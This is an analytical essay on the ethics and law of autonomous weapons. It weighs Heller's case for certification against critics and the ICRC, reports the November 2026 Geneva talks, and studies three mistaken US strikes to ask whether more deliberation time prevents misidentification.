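Heller may well be right that soldiers rarely refuse, but the number of massacres can't show how rarely, because it leaves out the massacres that soldiers refused to commit. Even a few refusals can matter. A large massacre carried out by soldiers needs hundreds of people to cooperate, and any of them might warn the victims, tell a journalist or testify later. If a dozen operators could do the same with machines, far fewer people would be there to object.

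### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Schwarz and Renic accept that soldiers are flawed, but object that Heller compares real soldiers with machines he imagines will exist. Autonomous systems often learn from small, artificial or unsuitable datasets, and may fail when conditions differ even slightly from those in training. Image-recognition software has trouble with bad weather, poor-quality images and the many ways human bodies move. Violent behaviour is especially hard to recognise because there are too few examples to learn from.

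Schwarz and Renic also object to Heller's evidence. To support the claim that machines recognise objects as well as people do, he cites a figure of 94.78 per cent from Malong Technologies, a Chinese company whose software sorts photographs of consumer goods. For telling real guns from fake ones, he cites the "nearly 95% certainty" of a scanner called PatScan. They traced that number to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

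Even if the number were accurate, it would be less reassuring than it sounds. In a market of 1,000 people, ten of them carrying guns, a scanner that was right 95 per cent of the time about both armed and unarmed people would flag nine or ten of the armed people and about fifty of the unarmed ones. Roughly five out of every six people it flagged would have no gun. A security guard could search everyone flagged, but a weapon that fired at them all would kill about fifty unarmed people.

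Heller replied in 2025 with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He agrees that people should distrust companies' claims and says he may be too optimistic, but he denies that his argument requires a perfect machine. He would permit an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it could comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in crowded cities. He says he will gladly join the campaign against autonomous weapons if they can't make war more humane.

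Heller adds that the complaints about data and testing apply to people as well. An army can't train recruits in every situation they might meet, or make them truly afraid of dying during an exercise. A robot can practise far more often, and its trainers don't need to recreate fear or fatigue because it will feel neither in battle. He also thinks machines are suited to applying much of the law, because the law mostly relies on visible signs. A soldier who wants to surrender isn't surrendering until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. But Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

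This position is much more careful than the claim that machines will make war humane, and it is hard to fault as a rule for deciding when to use a weapon. Heller's point about training is weaker. A robot isn't afraid, but it has to cope with smoke, jamming, decoys and enemies who change their appearance once they learn what it looks for. Testing a robot without these is as unrealistic as training a recruit without danger. Heller also says that his prediction, unlike his critics' faith in people, could be proved false. In principle it could, but he sets no date, so poor performance in any given year won't refute it.

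His critics have a similar problem. Heller complains that he can't tell whether they refuse to compare machines with humans at all or just expect machines to do worse. If they reject the comparison, they have to explain why civilians should die for the sake of human judgement. If they just expect machines to do worse, good enough results would have to change their minds.

Records from the battlefield would be better evidence than either the psychology or the companies' figures. Heller mentions the use of weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and of two types of drone in Ukraine. He notes that a person normally supervises those drones and that it is unclear whether anyone has used them fully autonomously. In his rejoinder, Heller cites a 2024 New York Times report from Ukraine about a quadcopter that locked on to a man and then followed him with its camera,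 without a pilot. Following a man is much easier than working out whether he is a fighter. Neither the rejoinder nor Schwarz and Renic's reply gives figures for how often an autonomous weapon has killed the wrong people.

Automated weapons have made fatal mistakes even in the air, where Heller is optimistic about them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Identifying a target can therefore go badly wrong even in a sky with few civilians. The batteries had human crews, however, so we can't tell from these deaths what the system would have done alone.

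Schwarz and Renic also consider the number of attacks. They cite a report that a user of Project Maven, an American system that finds targets, could sign off on as many as eighty in an hour. A person still approves each attack, but the pace suggests that armies want automation to help them attack more targets in less time. If they want the same from autonomous weapons, the increase in attacks could cause more wrongful deaths even with a lower error rate per attack.

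To test Heller's prediction, an army would have to record whether a person or the software selected the target in each attack, and let independent investigators establish who died. It could then compare autonomous drones with piloted ones on the same front. Comparing only the total deaths would be misleading, because commanders would probably send the autonomous drones where jamming was heaviest or civilians were fewest. Investigators would need to compare attacks on similar targets in similar places, and estimate how many attacks the army would have made without the autonomous drones.

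## The argument that people can deliberate before the weapon is launched

Heller would allow an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it could comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers. Before an army uses the weapon, someone has to decide whether it meets that standard, and other people will already have made choices that affect whom it kills. Those who take a middle position in the debate think these earlier decisions can provide the deliberation that Heyns found missing.

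### The people behind the weapon in the valley

Years before the attack on the rocket launcher, designers chose the weapon's sensors, which determined what it could detect. Radar might pick out a launcher but would miss raised hands. Engineers wrote the target profile, the stored description that the weapon compares with what it detects, and decided how close a match it needed before firing. A stricter threshold would mean fewer strikes on seed drills but more missed launchers, so whoever set it was also deciding how much danger farmers should bear. Testers tried the weapon on decoys and farm machinery, and lawyers reviewed it, as the First Additional Protocol requires for new weapons. Finally, the officer chose the valley and the two hours.

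All these people had time to think, and any of them could have pictured a farmer dying because of a careless choice and chosen more carefully. They could even have made the profile more merciful, for instance by exempting launchers that were driving away from the fighting, but none of them could look at the truck under the trees.

### Certification in place of control

"Meaningful human control" usually requires more than this. Heller reports that most versions follow three conditions set by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on such weapons. A person must be fully aware of what is happening in the target area and able to react to changes. She must have enough time to deliberate about the target, including whether the attack is necessary and proportionate. She must also be able to stop the attack quickly.

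Heller doubts that people can do this in combat. A supervisor doesn't know when the weapon will find a target. She can watch the screen closely for hours, which people do badly, or relax until something happens and then suddenly have to make a life-and-death judgement, which makes mistakes more likely. She may also trust the machine too much or too little. Heller expects these problems to get worse as weapons become faster and attack in swarms, until nobody can follow what they are doing.

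He therefore prefers "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before the weapon starts searching, people must choose a lawful target, group of targets or class of targets, and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. Cummings calls the alternative, control during the attack, an "illusory concept".

Heller's main reason is that people have more time to think before a weapon is launched than during a battle. Psychologists distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and he argues that soldiers and supervisors in a battle have to rely on the quick kind. Programmers and the people who activate weapons can usually think slowly. They are away from the noise, less tired and less angry, and they can study how the weapon performed on earlier missions. He accepts that they have biases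 too, but expects those biases to do less damage.

The calm deliberation that Heller describes fits the programmers better than the people who activate the weapons. A lieutenant whose platoon is under mortar fire may launch an autonomous weapon within thirty seconds, and she will be as frightened as any soldier with a rifle. To ensure calm deliberation, an army would have to forbid such launches or limit them to places where someone had already considered whether to use the weapon.

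Tests also provide less assurance than the word "certification" suggests. If a weapon attacks none of the 1,000 civilian vehicles it is shown in tests, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it would attack fewer than three in every thousand vehicles of that kind. That still allows for up to thirty mistaken attacks, on average, if the weapon examines 10,000 civilian vehicles in a war, and the estimate holds only if the war resembles the tests. If the software goes on learning after the tests, the weapon in use is no longer the one that was tested.

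Certification is still useful. An army should test its weapons, and most supporters of human control would want it to. Heller's more controversial claim is that a properly certified weapon doesn't need human supervision.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use it to attack. It does not explicitly require meaningful control or certification. The department issued the directive in 2012 and kept this standard when it revised the text in January 2023. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, so they don't want a single rule.

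Much of the 2023 directive concerns decisions before launch. It calls for realistic testing, and in most cases senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the forces receive it. The weapon should complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it should stop or get further instructions from the operator. Anyone who authorises or operates it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

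The officer in the valley could meet this standard, because he exercised judgment over the use of force in the morning, even though he had no control over what happened at ten past three. But the word "appropriate" sets no limit by itself. If his superiors thought two days was an appropriate length of time, nothing in the phrase would rule it out. They would have to find a limit in the law of war or in their own sense of what a person ought to decide.

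### Whether the officer intended this attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, made the best-known case against relying on earlier decisions. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed an ICRC meeting with outside experts, describes a user in much the same position as the officer in the valley. She has approved a type of target, an area and a period, but she hasn't told the weapon to attack the vehicle on that corner now. The ICRC wrote that "it can be argued" that she is therefore not applying her intent to each specific attack.

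The ICRC put this part cautiously but concluded more firmly that it is "not enough" that people built the weapon, sent it out and switched it on. Someone's reasons for launching it must also connect directly with what happens in the attack, though the ICRC left open how close that connection has to be. It has kept the same description since then, and the ICRC (2026) again emphasised that the user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike.

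A general intention is often enough to make someone responsible, so the argument isn't really about responsibility, although it sounds as if it were. If a man poisons the sugar bowl in an office kitchen, intending to kill whoever uses it, no court would excuse him because he didn't know the victim would be the accountant. The ICRC also thinks the officer in the valley is responsible. In KIOS's *Killer robots*, an NPR report from November 2026, one of the ICRC's legal advisers said that the commander remains accountable for the use of force.

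A better version of the argument is about justification. The ICRC distinguishes between explaining what caused an attack and giving an ethical reason for it. If the truck driver's widow asks why the weapon killed him, the officer can explain that the sensor data matched the profile and why he wanted to destroy launchers in that valley. But she may want to know why anyone killed her husband when his hands were in the air, and the officer can't give her a reason because he didn't know they were raised.

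If the driver had been preparing to fire a rocket, the officer's general reason would have been enough. The argument is therefore strongest when something about the particular case is likely to matter and the user can't foresee it. How often that happens depends on the target, the place and how long the weapon is active, so the disagreement is less absolute than talk of missing intentions suggests.

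### Torpedoes, mines and area fire

Heller replies to the ICRC that armies have used weapons and tactics with the same gap for decades "without ethical objection". His examples differ considerably in what they leave undecided.

The Mark 46 torpedo has been in service since the early 1960s. When a helicopter crew get a sonar contact, they can drop the torpedo, and it will pursue any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine, which the United States used during the Cold War, lay in deep water. It could distinguish enemy submarines from friendly ones by their sound, and would fire a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came close enough.

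Area fire doesn't need electronics. In reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot at a suspected hiding place to make the enemy move or shoot back. In barrage fire, they fire across a whole area instead of aiming at a particular target. Heller says soldiers using such tactics intend to attack a space and presume that anyone or anything they hit there is a lawful target.

| Weapon or tactic | What the user has chosen | Where it will strike | When it will strike |
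|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | A particular building | An exact point | At a known time |
| Reconnaissance by fire | A suspected position | That position | Now |
| Mark 46 torpedo | Usually one sonar contact | Near the contact | Within minutes |
| CAPTOR mine | Any Soviet submarine | Within range of the mine | Unknown, possibly months later |
| The weapon in the valley | Launchers of one type | Somewhere in the valley | Within two hours |

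The Mark 46 torpedo supports Heller's argument less than he suggests. The crew usually drop it because they have detected something. The torpedo might home in on a different submarine, but the crew are responding to a particular contact at a particular moment, much like a pilot who picks out a truck and lets the missile guide itself.

Soldiers who use reconnaissance by fire don't know who is at the position they shoot at, but they choose the place and the time, as an artillery gunner does. The ICRC says that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose either of these, or the specific target. The soldiers can also look at the position first and stop shooting if a child runs out.

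CAPTOR is his best example. Whoever laid the mine had no contact to react to, and didn't know which submarine would arrive or when. By those measures the officer in the valley decided more than the navy did, since his weapon searched for only two hours. In a paper for a meeting of governments, the ICRC (2016) described such weapons as torpedoes that wait underwater for long periods and can attack autonomously.

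Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that the Mark 46 and CAPTOR are not comparable with the weapons that worry critics, which will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters and will act with far more autonomy. They don't say much about why the broader parameters matter, but one possible reason is that they make it harder to foresee when an attack would be wrong. CAPTOR's designers could foresee nearly everything that would make an attack wrong, apart from the war ending while the mine was still active. A Soviet submarine was always a military vessel, it carried no passing civilians, and its crew were unlikely to surrender while submerged.

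Heller can respond that AI might make targeting narrower. He quotes the philosopher Deane-Peter Baker, who points out that artillery may have to cover an area with explosives, whereas a well-designed autonomous weapon could look for certain objects within it. In that respect, a barrage is far less discriminating than the weapon over the valley. So Schwarz and Renic are right about some autonomous weapons, but autonomous weapons don't have to target broadly.

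Heller's list also leaves out the anti-personnel landmine, which many governments agreed to ban in 1997. Whoever lays one knows where it is but not who will step on it or when. The ICRC says that the lack of control over how long mines stayed active contributed to their indiscriminate effects and eventual prohibition. CAPTOR and the landmine are both set off by an unknown victim, but people objected much more to the landmine, which was laid on footpaths.

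### Ten minutes over the sea and ten hours over a town

Imagine two officers who each launch an autonomous weapon. The first commands a frigate and believes that enemy missile boats are about to cross a stretch of open water. She sends a weapon to search a patch of sea five kilometres across for boats of that class. If it finds none within ten minutes, it will drop into the water. Her radar shows no other vessel within ten kilometres of the patch. A fishing boat doing ten knots covers about three kilometres in ten minutes, so none could reach the patch before the search ends.

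The second officer sends a weapon to circle over a town of 20,000 people from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and look for pickup trucks with heavy machine guns mounted on the back. Testers have certified that it wrongly attacks one in a thousand of the harmless vehicles it examines. If it examines 3,000 harmless vehicles that day, he should expect about three mistaken attacks. The same error rate would hardly matter over the empty sea, because there are no harmless vessels to mistake for missile boats.

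The frigate commander can foresee almost everything relevant. She doesn't know which boats will come, but any boat the weapon finds will be military, and no bystander will be near it. The officer in the town can foresee that there will be a market in the morning and that school will finish at two, but not where the trucks will be at those times.

He also has trouble judging proportionality. Suppose he expects ten successful attacks, nine on empty ground and one outside the school that kills ten children. That averages one civilian death per truck destroyed, which he might consider acceptable. But the attack outside the school could still be excessive, and a drone crew would probably have waited for the truck to drive on. He can forbid attacks near the school between two and three o'clock, but he can't plan around a funeral procession that nobody has told him about.

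Both officers can feel something for the people they may kill. The frigate commander can picture the crews of a few boats on a particular stretch of water within the next ten minutes. If she hears an explosion and later learns that twenty sailors died, she can connect them to her decision and feel guilty about them. But she can't foresee everything. If one crew decide to surrender in the eighth minute, the weapon may not detect it, and she can't spare them.

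The officer in the town can care about its people as a group. He might imagine someone like his own sister at the market, feel uneasy, and cut the weapon's flight from ten hours to two. Empathy would then have changed his decision, and it might save more lives than a merciful soldier could. But he can't respond to a particular woman crossing the street, because when he decides, nobody knows that she will be there. His guilt afterwards depends on someone telling him whom the weapon killed. The testers who certified it are even further away, and may only ever see the dead as a change in the error rate.

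How much the user can know before launch about who might be hit depends on both how long the weapon is in use and where. If the frigate commander's weapon were in use for ten hours, a fishing boat could travel about 185 kilometres in that time, so the commander's radar picture would soon be useless. If the weapon over the town flew for only ten minutes, just after a drone had filmed the streets, its user would know much more about who was nearby, but still couldn't know who was about to step out of a doorway.

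A radio link could help over the town. The ICRC sees a strong argument for constant supervision, with the ability to switch the weapon off, because circumstances can change at any time after launch. But the supervision would last ten hours, and Heller thinks people do such work badly. An army could instead divide the day into sixty flights of ten minutes and require a fresh decision before each one. This would be somewhat slower, but it would keep the officer's information recent, and it might work if he didn't start approving the flights out of habit.

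Deciding beforehand therefore works well for the frigate commander but poorly for the officer in the town, even if the officer is more conscientious.

### What governments mean by human control

Governments can agree that human control matters without agreeing on what it requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought the "constructive ambiguity" of the phrase "meaningful human control" helped diplomats talk to one another, but that the phrase needed more precise content before it could go into a treaty.

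Such language can be ambiguous. In a statement to a 2016 meeting, which the ICRC quotes, Germany rejected letting an autonomous system take life-and-death decisions alone "without any possibility for a human intervention". A critic could say this rules out the weapon in the valley, because nobody could intervene after the launch. A supporter of certification could reply that people intervened at every stage before it.

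The ICRC is less opposed to earlier decisions than its argument about intent suggests. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. The restrictions proposed in the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* include limits on a weapon's targets, how long it operates and the area it covers. With tight enough limits, the frigate commander could presumably launch her weapon. So the ICRC accepts that people can sometimes do enough of their deliberating in advance when the target is an object, although her attack would also kill sailors.

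KIOS reports that Pope Leo XIV supports the call for binding rules. In 2018, the ICRC listed the Holy See among more than thirty states that had raised ethical concerns about handing over life-and-death decisions.

The United States has long preferred a non-binding text. After a similar conference in December 2021, its delegation argued that such a text would help clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Russia also opposes binding rules, and Israel had indicated its reluctance before the 2026 talks began.

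A government can oppose a treaty without sharing Heller's view of certification. It might think existing law is sufficient or want to keep its options open. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. That motive would lead them to resist rules about testing almost as much as rules about supervision.

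### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments debated these positions at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

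The delegates could work from a text on which a group of governmental experts had reached consensus. Human Rights Watch (2026), writing shortly before the conference, described it as "elements for an instrument". The experts had not settled whether the instrument should be binding. Their 2025 working draft called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. This wording could let the frigate commander rely on what she knew at launch, but require someone to watch the weapon over the town. It could also let a government decide that its own weapons needed no supervision.

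Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. In October, 163 states had backed the same step in a UN General Assembly committee resolution.

On the first day Russia delayed the proceedings by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Some delegations also refused to let the mandate say "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. English-language reports give the replacement as "develop" or "elaborate".

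The compromise gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that they will continue developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

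Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. If the states can't reach consensus, supporters of a treaty may turn to the UN General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots had already suggested. A treaty negotiated there wouldn't need the agreement of Russia or the United States, but it wouldn't bind them unless they joined.

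## Does more time lead to better decisions?

Most definitions of human control require time to deliberate, and Heller prefers decisions made before launch partly because people can make them slowly. Both positions rest on the assumption that people choose targets better when they have longer to think. Three American attacks that killed civilians by mistake allow a rough check of that assumption, because official investigators worked out what the people involved knew and when. A ship's captain had a few minutes to decide in 1988, soldiers in Afghanistan had about four hours in 2010, and a team watching Kabul had eight hours in 2021.

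### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was on its way to Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by fighters and airliners, and flew towards the ship. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, knew about a possible threat for only about three minutes and forty seconds of that time.

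The crew misidentified the aircraft early on. Warships query an aircraft by radio, and its transponder replies with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his screen, but for almost ninety seconds his equipment stayed set to receive replies from the area around the airfield. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the identification.

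Rogers delayed firing, but the information he received got worse while he waited. He had told his superiors that he would engage at twenty nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, and his air-defence adviser urged him to do so. He waited because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind a fighter might emit. When the aircraft was about fifteen miles away, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, and he grew more agitated until he was yelling. The ship's recordings show that it climbed the whole way. The adviser passed the reports on to Rogers without checking his own readout, which would have shown the altitude increasing. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, though the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently.

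Navy medical specialists suggested that the man had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". He was sure that the aircraft was an F-14, it had ignored repeated warnings, and an attacking fighter might well descend. (The airliner's pilot was probably busy with air traffic control and not listening to the warning channel.)

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one more piece of information would have settled the question for Rogers, who already had several reasons to suspect the aircraft and very little time. Crowe thought twenty or thirty seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, which was long enough for the adviser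 to glance at his readout.

Another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its crew judged it non-hostile and turned to other things seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. They had roughly as much time as Rogers's crew, but they weren't in a gun battle and hadn't convinced themselves they were looking at a fighter.

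### Four hours over Uruzgan

American special forces landed in Uruzgan province, in central Afghanistan, early on 21 February 2010 to look for insurgents. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* describes two SUVs and a pickup truck coming down a dirt road about three and a half miles away before dawn. A Predator drone crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida and the crew of an AC-130 gunship tracked the convoy for more than four hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). The ground commander concluded that insurgents were trying to get round his flank, and helicopters attacked the vehicles.

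The vehicles were carrying more than thirty civilians. The attack killed up to 23 of them and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The investigators credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" for letting the situation develop for several hours. Yet he didn't clearly understand who was in the vehicles or which way they were heading. The command posts above him failed to give him the evidence that the vehicles posed no threat, and the drone crew ignored or played down similar evidence. The investigators called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

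Some analysts had seen children, but the drone pilot and the Army captain who called in the strike disregarded their warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. In the cockpit transcript, people the analysts had called children were later called "adolescents", and the crew reasoned that an adolescent could carry a rifle. The commander's patience did little to protect him, because most of what he learned during those hours came through people who had already made up their minds.

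A long watch can also include short deadlines. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that at 5:31 the AC-130's commander warned that he was almost out of fuel and could stay only five more minutes unless he was going to fire. The gunship left, and the helicopters attacked later. Their crews had watched these people for far less time than the drone crew had, but Stars and Stripes reported that they stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing and suspected that there were women below.

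### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. A strike cell, the team that directs air strikes, then tried to find the next attacker. In a U.S. Central Command (2021) briefing, its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said that the team and leaders at the airport had received more than sixty pieces of intelligence about threats in the 36 hours before the team's strike. Some of it conflicted, but a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly.

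At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the staff had linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and its occupants collected a bag. As many as six drones had been assigned to watch the compound. The staff followed the car around the city all day, while men got in and out and moved bags and jugs. At 4:53 p.m., when the car was parked in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the staff hit it with a missile, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation.

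Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people about the strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he thought the error was connecting the intelligence with that particular house and car. Once the staff had made that connection, ordinary events looked sinister. For example, the bag was a computer bag, like the one the airport bomber had used three days earlier. Said told reporters that "you can also interpret it as benign", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike, though only to someone looking hard for one.

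The strike cell cared about civilians. They fired while the car was parked, partly to avoid hurting bystanders, and set the missile to explode inside it. But they had mistaken an aid worker for a bomber, and his family was in the courtyard they had chosen as the safer place to strike.

McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", but he also said that his staff had lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning a person's usual routine. Both statements can be true, because eight hours was long enough to collect many observations of a day that looked unusual, but too short to learn that it was a normal day for Ahmadi. After a week, the staff might have noticed that he kept driving the same colleagues to the same office.

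According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said pointed out that he had weeks to study material that the strike cell had to judge in hours. He also knew from the start that the car was harmless, which probably helped him at least as much as the extra time. Similarly, when reports of civilian casualties came in, the strike cell went back to its footage and found a few partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. The cell had the same footage when it fired, but it was looking for a bomber then.

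### What the extra hours added

| Attack | Time from first sighting | Early mistake | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 minutes | Crew attributed another aircraft's code to the airliner | Readouts showed the aircraft climbing |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | About 4 hours | Soldiers and drone crew took a civilian convoy for insurgents | Analysts had seen children |
| Kabul, 2021 | 8 hours | Staff connected an aid worker's car with a planned bombing | A child was visible, and the car's movements had innocent explanations |

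In each case people made an early mistake and interpreted what followed in light of it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. It can make people more certain the longer they watch, because they keep finding things that seem to fit. Someone who glances at a white car for ten seconds knows he has seen very little, but the strike cell watched for eight hours, and every stop, bag and passenger seemed to support the same conclusion.

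The cases show that hours of watching aren't enough by themselves to ensure a good decision, but three failures can't show that longer watching generally makes decisions worse. The cases also differ in more than time. Rogers was in a gun battle, while the drone crew in Nevada were in no danger. Said recommended that strike cells adopt a procedure to counter confirmation bias, which would include asking what else they might be looking at. Someone could have asked that within a minute of seeing the computer bag.

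### Three signs that he is a combatant

A short calculation with invented numbers shows why extra observations sometimes add nothing. A drone crew are watching a man in a place where one in ten of the men they watch is a combatant. Before they see anything suspicious, the odds that he is one are 1 to 9. They then see him visit a house that they believe militants use. Suppose that 80 per cent of combatants would appear to do this, but only 20 per cent of civilians, including those who visit a house that the crew have identified wrongly. The sign is therefore four times as likely if he is a combatant, and the crew should multiply the odds by four:

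new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if he is a combatant ÷ chance of the sign if he is a civilian)

That makes the odds 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. Now suppose that two more signs appear, each also four times as likely for a combatant. If the signs are independent, the crew can multiply by four each time:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, or about 88 per cent

Signs are "independent" here if seeing one makes the others no more or less likely, both among combatants and among civilians. An intercepted phone call and a witness who knows the man might be independent if neither the caller nor the witness had heard about the house.

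But suppose instead that the crew see the man load some jugs into a car and then talk to a stranger. Civilians do both all the time. The crew find them suspicious only because they think he has come from a militants' house, and they would find them equally suspicious whether he was a bomber or an aid worker. Each of these observations should therefore multiply the odds by one:

1/9 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4/9, or about 31 per cent

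If the crew treat all three signs as independent, they will be 88 per cent sure when they should be 31 per cent sure. In a hundred such attacks, they would expect to kill about 12 civilians but would actually kill about 69. If they are wrong about the house in this case, even the first sign is worthless and the probability goes back to 10 per cent.

Real observations usually fall in between. If the jugs and the stranger each multiplied the odds that the man was a combatant by one and a half, the odds would come to 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance, so watching would have helped, but much less than the crew thought.

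False confidence also makes a mistake harder to correct. Suppose an analyst now reports that the man has a small child with him, which is ten times as likely if he is a civilian. Someone who had correctly put the odds that he was a combatant at 4 to 9 would lower them to 4 to 90, a chance of about 4 per cent, and would surely not fire. The overconfident crew, who had put the odds at 64 to 9, would lower them to 64 to 90. They would still see a chance of about 42 per cent that he was a combatant, and might be tempted to decide that the child was a teenager.

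The same problem arises with the three men who supported the false report on the Vincennes. Their agreement would have been strong evidence if each had read the altitude for himself, but it added little to one man's word if they had all heard him shouting on the same circuit.

More time does not by itself lead to better decisions. It helps when it allows independent information to arrive, such as a report from someone on the ground or a view from another direction, or when someone uses it to test the first assumption. An officer who approves a machine's proposed target in a few seconds has little chance of getting such information. But without new information or a test of the first assumption, a crew can watch all day and learn very little.

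### How often identity is the problem

Misidentification seems to be common enough for these cases to matter. Heller's figure of 70 per cent of civilian deaths comes from the law professor Gregory McNeal. He attributed only 8 per cent of the collateral damage in recent American operations to decisions that the military advantage was worth the expected civilian harm, and the remaining 22 per cent to malfunctioning weapons. Heller's other figure, about half for Afghanistan, comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military.

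The estimates cover different operations, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. They also depend on military records, which miss some deaths. When the record lists a dead farmer as a fighter, nobody counts him as a misidentified civilian, so the true share could be higher.

If McNeal is even roughly right, most of these deaths happened because the attackers mistook civilians for fighters, not because anyone gave civilian lives too little weight. More time to reflect on whether an attack is proportionate won't help much if everyone is wrong about who the target is.

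Drones can watch for much longer than most crewed aircraft. But the geographer Derek Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, cites a study of Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 which found drones ten times as likely as conventional strike aircraft to cause civilian casualties. This doesn't show that watching longer causes mistakes, because drones may have flown different missions and their crews may have had less suitable training. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that long surveillance reliably protects civilians.

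### Patience as a policy

The best evidence for waiting comes from the same war. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who had just taken command in Afghanistan, told his forces to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops under fire from a compound would often have to withdraw, or surround it and wait, although they could still call for air support to defend themselves. McChrystal acknowledged that this would put them at greater risk.

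According to the UN mission in Afghanistan, forces on the government's side killed 828 civilians in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. These deaths fell even though the number of American troops roughly tripled and the fighting grew heavier, while the number of civilians killed by insurgents rose. McChrystal's rules can't explain the whole decline, since they came only halfway through 2009 and he also changed training and tactics. But deaths from air strikes fell especially sharply, from 552 to 171, as one would expect if the restrictions on air strikes were working.

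The restrictions probably saved lives in ways that had little to do with better thinking. While troops wait outside a compound, a family can walk out or the gunmen can slip away. The troops may also see a woman hanging out washing, which is good independent evidence about who lives there. In Uruzgan, less than eight months after McChrystal's order, the soldiers also waited, but nobody used the time to test the belief that the convoy was hostile.

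Some soldiers thought this restraint was getting them killed. They most often cite an ambush at Ganjgal in September 2009, where American and Afghan troops called repeatedly for artillery and air support and did not get enough of it in time. Five Americans died, one of them later from his wounds. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at a battalion headquarters, but the new rules may well have made a nervous staff more reluctant to approve fire. When General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he kept the policy, stressed the right to self-defence, and told subordinate commanders, some of whom had evidently been adding their own restrictions, not to do so without approval.

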